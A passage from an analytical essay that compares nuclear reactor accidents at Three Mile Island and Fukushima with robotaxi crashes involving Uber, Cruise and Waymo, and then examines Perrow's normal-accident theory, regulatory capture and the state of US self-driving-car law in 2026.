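| Still under study | Under construction and behind schedule | Its service is a few years away | Carries passengers now, years after the first deadlines |

The comparison between reactors and robotaxis is weakest for weight, which matters far more in a submarine than in a taxi, and strongest for the trivial items. Rickover's example was corrosion, which can be left out of a sketch of a reactor but takes years of work in a real one. A robotaxi service has similar problems, such as a door left open, which doesn't happen in a demonstration because an engineer shuts it. In February 2023 a Waymo car stopped in a San Francisco street and held up traffic because someone had not completely closed its back door, IEEE Spectrum reports.

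Rickover wrote that the academic designer can erase an error, while the practical designer "wears the mistake around his neck". He also thought that decision-makers heard too much from academic designers, who had time to give talks and did not know enough to worry. He had a stake in the argument, since his programme was competing for money with reactors that looked better on paper. But he acted on what he wrote. A former submarine commander recalls in the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990) that Rickover had large sections of pipe X-rayed, and tore out finished work when he only suspected a fault.

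The memo is about cost and delay, not the stronger claim that a single detail can wreck a plant or kill someone in the street. The evidence for that claim comes from accident investigations.

### Three Mile Island: a light on a panel

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and its pressure rose. Three seconds later a relief valve opened, as it should have, and at eight seconds the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. This sequence comes from the commission President Carter appointed, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny.

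At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open and cooling water kept pouring out. The valve's light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open, and that signal had stopped.

Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank that steadies the pressure of the cooling water. That level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so at four and a half minutes they shut off one emergency pump and cut the flow from another to a trickle.

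In the first 100 minutes about 32,000 gallons of water escaped, more than a third of what the cooling system held. The top of the core was soon uncovered. At 6:22 a.m., after a supervisor from the next shift had arrived and looked at the readings afresh, the operators closed a second valve behind the stuck one. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it eventually melted.

Several people could have known about the problem with the light. The utility had installed it only a year earlier as a fix, after an incident in which the operators had no indication that the valve was open. Relief valves had also stuck open at least nine times before in reactors by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, including once at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in an incident that began in much the same way. A thermometer on the pipe below the valve read 285°F, and the plant's procedures listed 200°F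 as a sign of an open valve. The operators discounted the reading because a small leak had kept that pipe hot for weeks.

Testing missed the problem mainly because engineers had focused their safety studies on a bigger accident, the sudden break of a large pipe. They did not class the relief valve as safety equipment, so it received less scrutiny. The manufacturer's training simulator could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level together with falling pressure. The operators first met that combination during a real accident, with more than a hundred alarms going off.

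### Fukushima Daiichi: generators in the basement

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the electricity grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and the diesel generators started. Cooling continued for about fifty minutes, until a wave roughly 14 metres high reached the reactor buildings, which stood 10 metres above the sea. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres.

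The water flooded the basements of the turbine buildings, where most of the generators stood. Two others in a separate building stayed dry, but they were useless because the switchgear that distributed their power was in a flooded basement. Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, so the lights and gauges in their control room stopped working.

Unit 1 failed first. It had a cooler that needed no pumps, because steam condensed in it and ran back to the reactor by gravity. But when the cooler's control circuits lost power, they shut its valves, as they would for a broken pipe. A Japanese government committee found that managers at the site believed for hours that the cooler was working. The fuel probably began to melt that evening, and a hydrogen explosion blew the top off the building at 15:36 the next day. Pumps driven by the reactors' own steam provided some cooling in Unit 3 until 13 March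 and in Unit 2 until 14 March.

Tokyo Electric had enough information to conclude that the backup generators would not survive a large tsunami. In 1991, seawater from a leaking pipe got into the Unit 1 turbine building and disabled one of its generators. In 2008, the company's engineers calculated that a large offshore earthquake could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres onto the site, and executives responded by commissioning further study.

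The staff tested the generators by starting them at regular intervals. The generators passed, and they also started correctly on the day of the earthquake. But a start test cannot reveal that one flood will disable all of them. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event disables both a piece of equipment and its backup. One generator at Unit 6 was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood, with its switchgear, where the water did not reach. It kept running, and the operators used it to save Units 5 and 6. This is probably the best evidence that details matter, because the units were at the same plant and hit by the same wave, and the result depended on where the equipment stood.

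### Tempe: a pedestrian without a past

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The automated system was driving, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

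| Seconds before impact | What the software registered or did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; the class is "other", and she is not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The class alternates between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | "Other", not moving, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
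| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | The pause ends; a warning sounds and the car starts to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The employee takes the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but stopped using those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software reclassified her, it treated her as a new object with no history of crossing. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

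Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because the system raised many false alarms, and braking hard for a false alarm is also dangerous. During the pause, the software checked the hazard again and the employee had a chance to act. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after the pause, the car did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

The effect of the pause is easy to estimate. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.2 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. A car braking hard on a dry road slows by about 7 metres per second each second, so after 22 metres its speed would have been √(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 7.8 metres per second (17 mph). Pedestrians usually survive being hit at that speed, but many die when hit at 39 mph, the car's actual speed at impact.

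The people who wrote the pause were counting on the employee to intervene. But Uber had reduced the crew from two to one a few months earlier, and this employee was watching a television programme on a phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it and Uber's own system would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated twenty versions of the crash with its system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in seventeen.

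The NTSB gave the employee's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor, so it did not see this as mainly a software accident. The employee's role also helps explain why road testing had not exposed the fault. A good test driver takes over well before a collision, so nobody sees what the software would have done. Pushing a dummy across a test track would have exposed the fault. When Uber later ran newer software on the sensor data from that night, the software identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking about four seconds before impact.

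### San Francisco: a collision on the wrong side

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at about 19 mph and stopped with her beneath it. It then drove forward again, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 mph before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

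Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. The software had lost track of the woman just before the impact, and calculated from her last estimated position that something had hit the side of the car. The car was programmed to stay where it was after a frontal collision, but to pull over and clear the lane after a side collision. One camera had her legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them as part of a person. The car finally stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds.

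The law expects human drivers to pull over after a minor collision, and San Francisco officials had been complaining about robotaxis that stopped and blocked the street. But a human driver who had just hit someone and did not know where the person had gone would get out and look. The people who wrote the car's rule for pulling over could have asked what the car should do in that situation.

It is less clear that more test driving would have helped. Cruise told NHTSA that, without a software change, a similar crash might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver, so the chance that they would already have met such a case was between about one in twenty and about even. Cruise reprogrammed the cars to stay put after this kind of collision. By then it had lost its permits, partly for giving regulators an incomplete account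 of the crash, and its robotaxis never again carried enough passengers to show whether the fix worked.

### Charles Perrow's normal accidents

The valve at Three Mile Island broke, but most of the equipment in these four accidents did what its designers had specified. The light went out when the signal stopped, the generators started on time, and Uber's software paused for one second. Tests usually check whether a part meets its specification. Such tests can't reveal a mistake in the specification or a problem in how two correct parts work together.

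The sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote a paper for the Kemeny commission, developed this into a general theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He sorted technologies by two properties. In a *complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a *tightly coupled* system, each step follows quickly from the one before, with no slack to let anyone stop the process and think. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can keep running despite most failures. A nuclear plant has both properties.

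Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a large one, however careful the staff are. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is one more part that can interact with the others. One of his cases is the Fermi reactor near Detroit. Its builders added metal plates late in the project as a safety measure, and in 1966 one came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt. The power-loss logic at Fukushima's Unit 1 did harm in a similar way.

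Uber's software fits the theory well. It discarded an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, paused before braking hard, and relied on a human to act during the pause. Each choice was defensible, but together they left no one to brake. A car is usually less tightly coupled than a reactor, because it can slow down and stop, while a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. That safety margin disappears at high speed, which may be why Waymo has had so much trouble with freeways.

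Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argued in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that it was not, because the industry had received clear warnings from earlier incidents and its managers had failed to pass them on. Fukushima fits Perrow's theory even less well, since one foreseeable flood caused most of the damage. The theory is also hard to test, because nobody has a scale for complexity or coupling, and almost any disaster looks complex once investigators have described it in enough detail.

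Aviation is the most awkward case for Perrow, who placed aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems. Stilgoe notes in Issues in Science and Technology that in 2017, for the first time since the jet age began, nobody died in a commercial passenger jet crash. He partly credits the NTSB, which takes lessons from each accident. So it is possible to make a dangerous system very safe one detail at a time. But learning from past accidents did not protect passengers from new engineering details. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down.

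### Messy practice and errors in code

Brian Wynne argued that the people who run a technology follow the rules much less neatly than experts tend to assume, and that even in the most elaborate systems they have to work some things out as they go along. Stilgoe applies this argument to cars. At Three Mile Island, for example, the written rule treated a temperature of 200°F in the hot pipe as a warning, but operators worked on the assumption that the pipe was always hot, which had been right until 28 March 1979.

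Streets are messy in the same way. A police officer waves cars through a red light, or a builder leaves a gap between two cones. Human drivers cope because they know what other people are trying to do, and much of that knowledge isn't in any traffic code.

Stilgoe adds that it can be hard to learn from a crash when nobody can find the detail that caused it. After the 2016 Autopilot death, an NTSB investigator said the data showed that the car had not detected the truck, but didn't show why. Engineers could take apart the relief valve from Three Mile Island, but they can't examine a neural network in the same way. The Tempe and San Francisco crashes were easier to explain because much of the fault lay in rules that people had written.

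In a related argument in IEEE Spectrum, Missy Cummings, an engineer who became NHTSA's senior safety adviser in late 2021, says that automation moves human error from the end of the chain of events behind a crash to the beginning, where people write the code. Coding errors are harder to deal with because they stay hidden until a particular situation triggers them. NHTSA found that a driver's error was the last event in the chain in 94 percent of crashes. Supporters of self-driving cars often cite this figure as the share of crashes that human drivers cause, although NHTSA said the error should not be read as the cause.

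Her clearest example is a crash in March 2023, when a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Lidar had measured the position of the bus correctly, but the software predicted that the back of the bus would be where an ordinary bus's would be, and it rejected the lidar data. In June 2022 another Cruise car began a left turn and then stopped in the middle of the intersection, because its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The other car was going too fast to turn, and hit the Cruise car.

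Cummings shows that human error persists after automation, but not that the amount stays the same. A company can correct a coding mistake in every car within days, which no one can do for drunk driving. An update can also put a new mistake into every car just as quickly. The shift she describes is not unique to AI. At Three Mile Island, the operators' final error followed earlier ones by the people who designed the control panel and the training.

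### Can companies fix the details one at a time?

Supporters of self-driving cars can reply that every detail described so far was easy to correct once someone had noticed it. They can argue that if companies use small incidents to find and remove faults, the cars will keep getting safer, as airliners did.

Waymo's recalls are the best available test of this view. Waymo owns its fleet, and its recalls usually consist of a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive. It recalled its software in February 2024 after two cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck, and again that June after a car hit a utility pole. In 2025 it recalled more than 1,200 cars after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, according to the Miami Herald. Its later recalls concern other faults, so some of the early repairs seem to have lasted.

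The school-bus repair went less well. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. Waymo's cars were programmed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. This had caused no trouble until the company changed how its software predicted other road users' behavior. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that, after the change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. This was the kind of interaction Perrow described, between two features that each made sense. The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and the first known violation came on 22 September.

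Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses. Michigan Public (2025) reports that in one of them, a student was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than people do, but the district reported five more incidents in November. Some of these may have happened before the cars involved were updated.

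On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin broke the same law in a different way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how the car stopped correctly and sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

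In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after the repair. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The problem may now be under control, though a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. Either way, the first repair removed only one cause of the behaviour.

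Waymo has had even less success with road works on freeways. In April 2026 six of its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learned of planned closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo took its cars off the freeways, rewrote the software and began returning them on 25 June.

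The new software did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). California barred them from its freeways starting 11 November. A spokesman for the state's motor vehicle department told KQED that the latest incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. It was still working on a remedy in late November.

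Two other recent recalls are harder to judge. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo responded by keeping its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely, while it developed a permanent solution. The other recall followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's hand signals until something blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished that update on 6 November. It is too soon to say whether the update has worked.

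This record gives some support to both sides. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed freeway lanes, so it was learning from near misses, which Uber failed to do before the Tempe crash. But Waymo's repairs lasted when the fault was narrow, like a truck towed at an odd angle, and failed when the situation could vary widely. Road crews set out their cones differently every night, so a car that has learned to recognise earlier closures may not recognise a new one.

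The nuclear industry had to make both kinds of repair. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to show the actual position of their relief valves, which dealt with one detail. After Fukushima, American plants bought portable pumps and generators, which can cool a reactor whatever has cut off its power. The second approach is more robust because nobody has to predict the next accident. A robotaxi's closest equivalent is to stop and ask a person for help, but the car in Austin did that and the person gave it the wrong answer.

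## The view that regulators were too weak

Somebody knew enough to prevent the accidents at Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Tempe before they happened. Critics ask why no regulator learned this and made the owners act on it. They argue that regulators relied on the industry for facts and expert staff, came to share its confidence, and wrote serious rules only after an accident.

### One agency to promote and regulate

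The AEC's commissioners had more reason to care about promoting nuclear power than about regulating it, because Congress judged them by how soon plants opened. The two duties openly conflicted in 1956, when the AEC had to decide whether to permit the Fermi reactor near Detroit. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already announced the ground-breaking. The agency's own safety experts advised that there was not yet enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC refused to publish the advice and granted a construction permit that summer. Labour unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the AEC because the agency could still refuse an operating licence if it had doubts once the plant was built. By the time of the ruling, the owners had largely finished the plant, and a refusal would have wasted most of the money spent on it.

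The AEC placed its safety research under the division that developed new reactors, not under its regulatory staff. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model. When they simulated a broken pipe, most of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the model's core. By then, utilities had ordered about a hundred reactors that would rely on the same kind of system. The AEC issued interim rules and opened public hearings in 1972, where engineers from its own laboratories testified that they did not trust those rules. At the end of 1973, the AEC lowered the highest permitted temperature of the fuel tubes from 2,300°F to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

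The hearings helped persuade Congress that one agency could not both promote and regulate nuclear power. In 1974 it split the AEC, giving research and promotion to a new energy agency and regulation to the NRC. But the NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and rules, so its practices changed more slowly than its responsibilities did.

The AEC was not always lax. Its staff discouraged a plan to build a reactor in the middle of New York City, and in 1964 their doubts about an earthquake fault led a California utility to abandon a site at Bodega Bay. But in both cases the utility had spent little compared with the price of a plant.

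### A limit on what the industry could owe

Fear of lawsuits was also holding the industry back. In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. That September, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which provided up to $500 million more in public money. The act also barred claims above the combined total of $560 million, which was 8 percent of Brookhaven's estimate for property damage.

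Companies are usually careful partly because they have to pay for the damage they cause and because their insurers inspect them. Congress removed most of that pressure from reactor owners while the only public agency regulating them was also promoting their industry.

The cap probably changed the owners' incentives less than these figures suggest, because no utility could have paid $7 billion anyway. In return for the cap, Congress in 1966 spared victims of a serious accident from having to prove negligence, and in 1975 it began gradually shifting the cost of compensation from the government to reactor owners. After an accident at any plant, each owner must now contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, and the whole fund totals about $16 billion. Every utility therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their reactors.

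### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators saw the water level in the pressuriser rise and cut off the emergency cooling, the same mistake that operators at Three Mile Island made eighteen months later. They realised what had happened after about twenty minutes and closed a second valve. The reactor was new and running at 9 percent of full power, so the core survived.

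Several people understood how serious this was. In November 1977 Joseph Kelly, an engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, proposed telling every customer to keep the emergency pumps running in such cases. In February 1978 a more senior colleague, Bert Dunn, warned that at higher power the same error could uncover the core. The customer service department worried that the new instruction might cause other problems by filling the system with water. It passed the question to another department, which did not act on it. Babcock & Wilcox had still not sent its customers any new instruction when the accident happened in March 1979.

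The NRC also had a chance to learn from the incident, but its investigators concentrated on the equipment instead of the operators' decision to stop the pumps. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent more than a year trying to interest his superiors in the plant's problems. He finally met with two of the commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

In October 1979, Kemeny's commission concluded that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. The agency put most of its effort into licensing new plants and had no system for finding patterns in incident reports from operating plants. The commission also found that the NRC had kept some of the AEC's promotional outlook after the split and had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

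The commission thought that the NRC and the utilities had both come to treat compliance with the many regulations as if it were safety, and that having so many rules could distract people from real dangers. It wanted more attention to training and to how operators behave. It also recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept the five and gave their chairman more power.

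### How the utilities began to police one another

In December 1979, the utilities opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a reactor joined. INPO collects incident reports, works out which incidents could happen elsewhere, and tells all its members what to do about them. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities inspects each plant and grades it. The chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

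In 1980 the typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year. By the late 1990s it did so less than once a year. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC was also demanding changes in those years and operators were gaining experience.

INPO also needed a regulator to back it up. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect, before the NRC shut the plant in March 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. Neither body prevented the next serious problem at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. NRC staff had wanted to close the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern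 for the owner's finances had influenced that decision.

### Regulators before Fukushima

Until 2012, Japan's nuclear safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. *Nuclear energy, uncertain risks, and democratic decisions* (Bunn, 2019) reports that reviewers led by the International Atomic Energy Agency had still concluded that the regulator was independent enough.

Bunn, who teaches nuclear policy at Harvard, attributes the Fukushima disaster to "risk delusions", by which he means that operators and regulators sincerely believed a severe accident was "practically unthinkable". He rejects four other common explanations. He does not think the disaster was mainly bad luck, because evidence of large tsunamis was available. He also doubts that managers knowingly took a high risk. He thinks Perrow's theory does not fit, because staff at a well-prepared site would have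 had hours or days to respond. Finally, he rejects the idea that the plant had drifted away from its safety rules, because it was following them.

Regulators can fall into what Bunn calls partial capture without anyone taking a bribe. They get most of their information from the companies they regulate, recruit experts from them, and may hope to work for them later. They also meet the same people at conferences and social gatherings. Bunn's remedies include better-funded regulators, sources of expert advice outside both government and industry, and the publication of all safety information that would not help a saboteur.

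He sees similar weaknesses in the United States. Under its "backfit rule", the NRC can usually order a safety improvement at an existing plant only if the improvement is substantial and its benefits exceed its costs. That comparison depends on how likely the agency thinks an accident is, which the Japanese regulator badly misjudged. After Fukushima, the NRC's staff advised requiring filtered vents, which let a reactor release pressure while holding back most of the radioactive material, but the commissioners voted against it. Japan and much of Europe now require them. The rule also protects owners from expensive demands that would achieve little, so it is a weakness only if the NRC's estimates of risk are too low.

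### Voluntary guidance for cars

American policy on self-driving cars began in September 2016, when the US Department of Transportation asked developers to send it a safety assessment letter covering fifteen topics. It also suggested that Congress might let it approve cars before they went on the road. A year later, under a new administration, the department cut the list to twelve topics, stopped pursuing advance approval and stressed that the assessments were voluntary. When the NTSB finished its investigation of the Tempe crash in November 2019, sixteen developers had submitted an assessment, while about sixty held testing permits in California alone. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory, but NHTSA did not.

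Congress came close to passing a law on self-driving cars. In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act without a recorded vote. The bill would have required safety assessments, stopped states from setting their own rules on how the cars perform, and let each maker sell up to 100,000 cars a year that did not meet every vehicle standard, compared with 2,500 under existing law. A similar bill stalled in the Senate in 2018, after several Democrats objected that it did too little for safety.

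That left the states in charge, and companies could choose among them. In December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of sixteen Uber test cars because Uber refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor publicly welcomed them. Fifteen months later, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg there. With a permit, California would have required Uber to report how often its test drivers had to take over, though the permit would not have corrected Uber's software.

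The most important federal rule dates from June 2021, when NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. At first they had one day to report a serious crash. In June 2025 the agency extended the deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes.

### What Cruise left out

The day after the San Francisco crash of October 2023, Cruise sent NHTSA a written report under the reporting order that described the collision but not the dragging. Cruise employees also met officials that day and tried to show them a video of the whole event, but the internet connection was poor, and nobody from Cruise told the officials what they might be missing. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than a hundred employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus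 them" attitude towards regulators.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff. The fines came later:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
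| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000, in an agreement that deferred prosecution for a false report |

Cruise's penalties total about $2.1 million, and the company had been losing several million dollars a day. California's suspension of its permits hurt Cruise far more, and was possible only because the state already required permits. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise before giving up on the robotaxis.

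Critics of weak oversight can cite the Cruise case as proof that companies will withhold what they are not forced to disclose. But the case shows that regulators in a light system can still punish concealment severely. Cruise lost its business in California within a month of a crash that a human driver had started and in which nobody died.

### The law in December 2026

Congress tried again in 2026. The new SELF DRIVE Act would set safety standards, override state laws on self-driving cars and allow cars without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* notes that it would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of these cars. In testimony that January on the package of bills that included it, Michael Brooks of the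 Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called some of the proposals "anti-consumer gifts to industry" that would weaken federal powers and wipe out state and local protections (Brooks, 2026).

A House subcommittee approved the bill on 10 February by 12 votes to 11, with every Democrat voting against it (Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* gives the arguments on both sides). One of them, Debbie Dingell of Michigan, had co-sponsored the bill. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that she withdrew her sponsorship but still expected the parties to agree on a law.

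They had not done so by June. A different committee had meanwhile approved rules for driverless trucks by 62 votes to 2, according to Peters, Fischer and Little's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer would have to present a "safety case", a documented argument that its truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The rules were part of a large transport bill. Congress extended the existing transport law to 11 December instead of replacing it before it ran out, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026).

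In early December 2026 the United States therefore still had no federal statute written for self-driving cars. The main rules were these:

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Approval before deployment | None at the federal level for a car that meets the ordinary vehicle standards; California requires permits from two agencies |
| Driving ability | No federal standard |
| Cars that lack equipment the standards require | The maker needs an exemption, for at most 2,500 cars a year |
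| Crashes | Companies must report them to NHTSA |
| Dangerous faults | The maker must recall the cars, and NHTSA can order it to |
| Traffic offences | State law applies, but many states have no clear way to penalise a company |

NHTSA has been removing old requirements faster than it has been adding new ones. In July 2026 Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, which Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) treats as a sign of official favour. The agency has also proposed to drop the rule that driverless cars must have a brake pedal. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in a Bloomberg interview carried in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that it also wants to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars and tests to measure them. He wants to finish before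 President Trump's term ends in January 2029. If NHTSA keeps to that schedule, the first federal test of how a driverless car drives could come more than eight years after Waymo began driverless rides for the public.

The department's strategy of September 2026 lists those safety standards beside the aims of removing barriers, expanding commercial service and promoting American interests abroad. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* calls this building cars "at the Speed of Trump". The AEC similarly combined safety with promotion, but it also developed reactors, while the department doesn't develop cars. NHTSA has also shown that it will confront a company. In September it began investigating Tesla for running its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi that lacks the usual controls, in Austin without an exemption, as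 Bode reported on the technology site Techdirt.

By October, states and cities had filled some of the gap (Aued, 2026, *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot*). They disagree widely. Texas required no permit for years, but passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to obtain one. Minneapolis's council voted to require a human safety monitor in every robotaxi, but the mayor vetoed the measure. A draft law in Washington, DC, would limit each operator to 200 cars (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). An Illinois bill for a pilot programme had stalled by mid-November (Shepherd, 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*).

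Even an ordinary traffic ticket is a problem when a car has no driver. DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, found that police and states were still working out how to punish the companies. Since July 2026, California's police have been able to send the company a "notice of noncompliance", which the company must pass on to the state's motor vehicle department.

### Britain and China

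Britain wrote its law before deploying self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a self-driving car before it can be used as one, and the car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them instead of assigning blame. Withholding safety information from the government, as Cruise did, is a crime for which senior managers can go to prison. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots before then, so there is little evidence yet of whether it works.

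Chinese cities license robotaxis in stages. A company usually starts with an employee in the car on a limited set of roads, then removes the employee, and then begins to charge fares. Officials can stop the process at any stage. But the cities also compete to attract the industry, so local officials both promote and regulate it, as the AEC did with nuclear power. They also publish much less about crashes than NHTSA does.

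### Learning from other companies' crashes

Babcock & Wilcox's failure to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse closely resembles one in aviation. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The government responded in 1976 with a confidential system, run by NASA, that lets pilots and controllers anywhere report near misses without fear of punishment.

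In *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Aleksandar Bauranov argues that robotaxi companies need something similar because they keep repeating one another's mistakes. Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier and tried to pull over. The barrier hooked onto the car, and the car pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles. Both cars moved after a collision when they should have stayed where they were. Bauranov also finds crashes in NHTSA's database in which robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. Passengers have also repeatedly opened doors into traffic.

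NHTSA's main tool is the recall, which works well for a part that is identical in every car of a model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can also describe an unsafe condition and require every airline with an affected aircraft to show that it has dealt with the problem. After an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, partly because ice had blocked its speed sensors, Airbus replaced the sensors on all aircraft of the same types, and airlines around the world had to train their pilots to recover from a stall at high altitude.

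Bauranov proposes four changes:

- a common set of categories for incidents, so that investigators can compare companies
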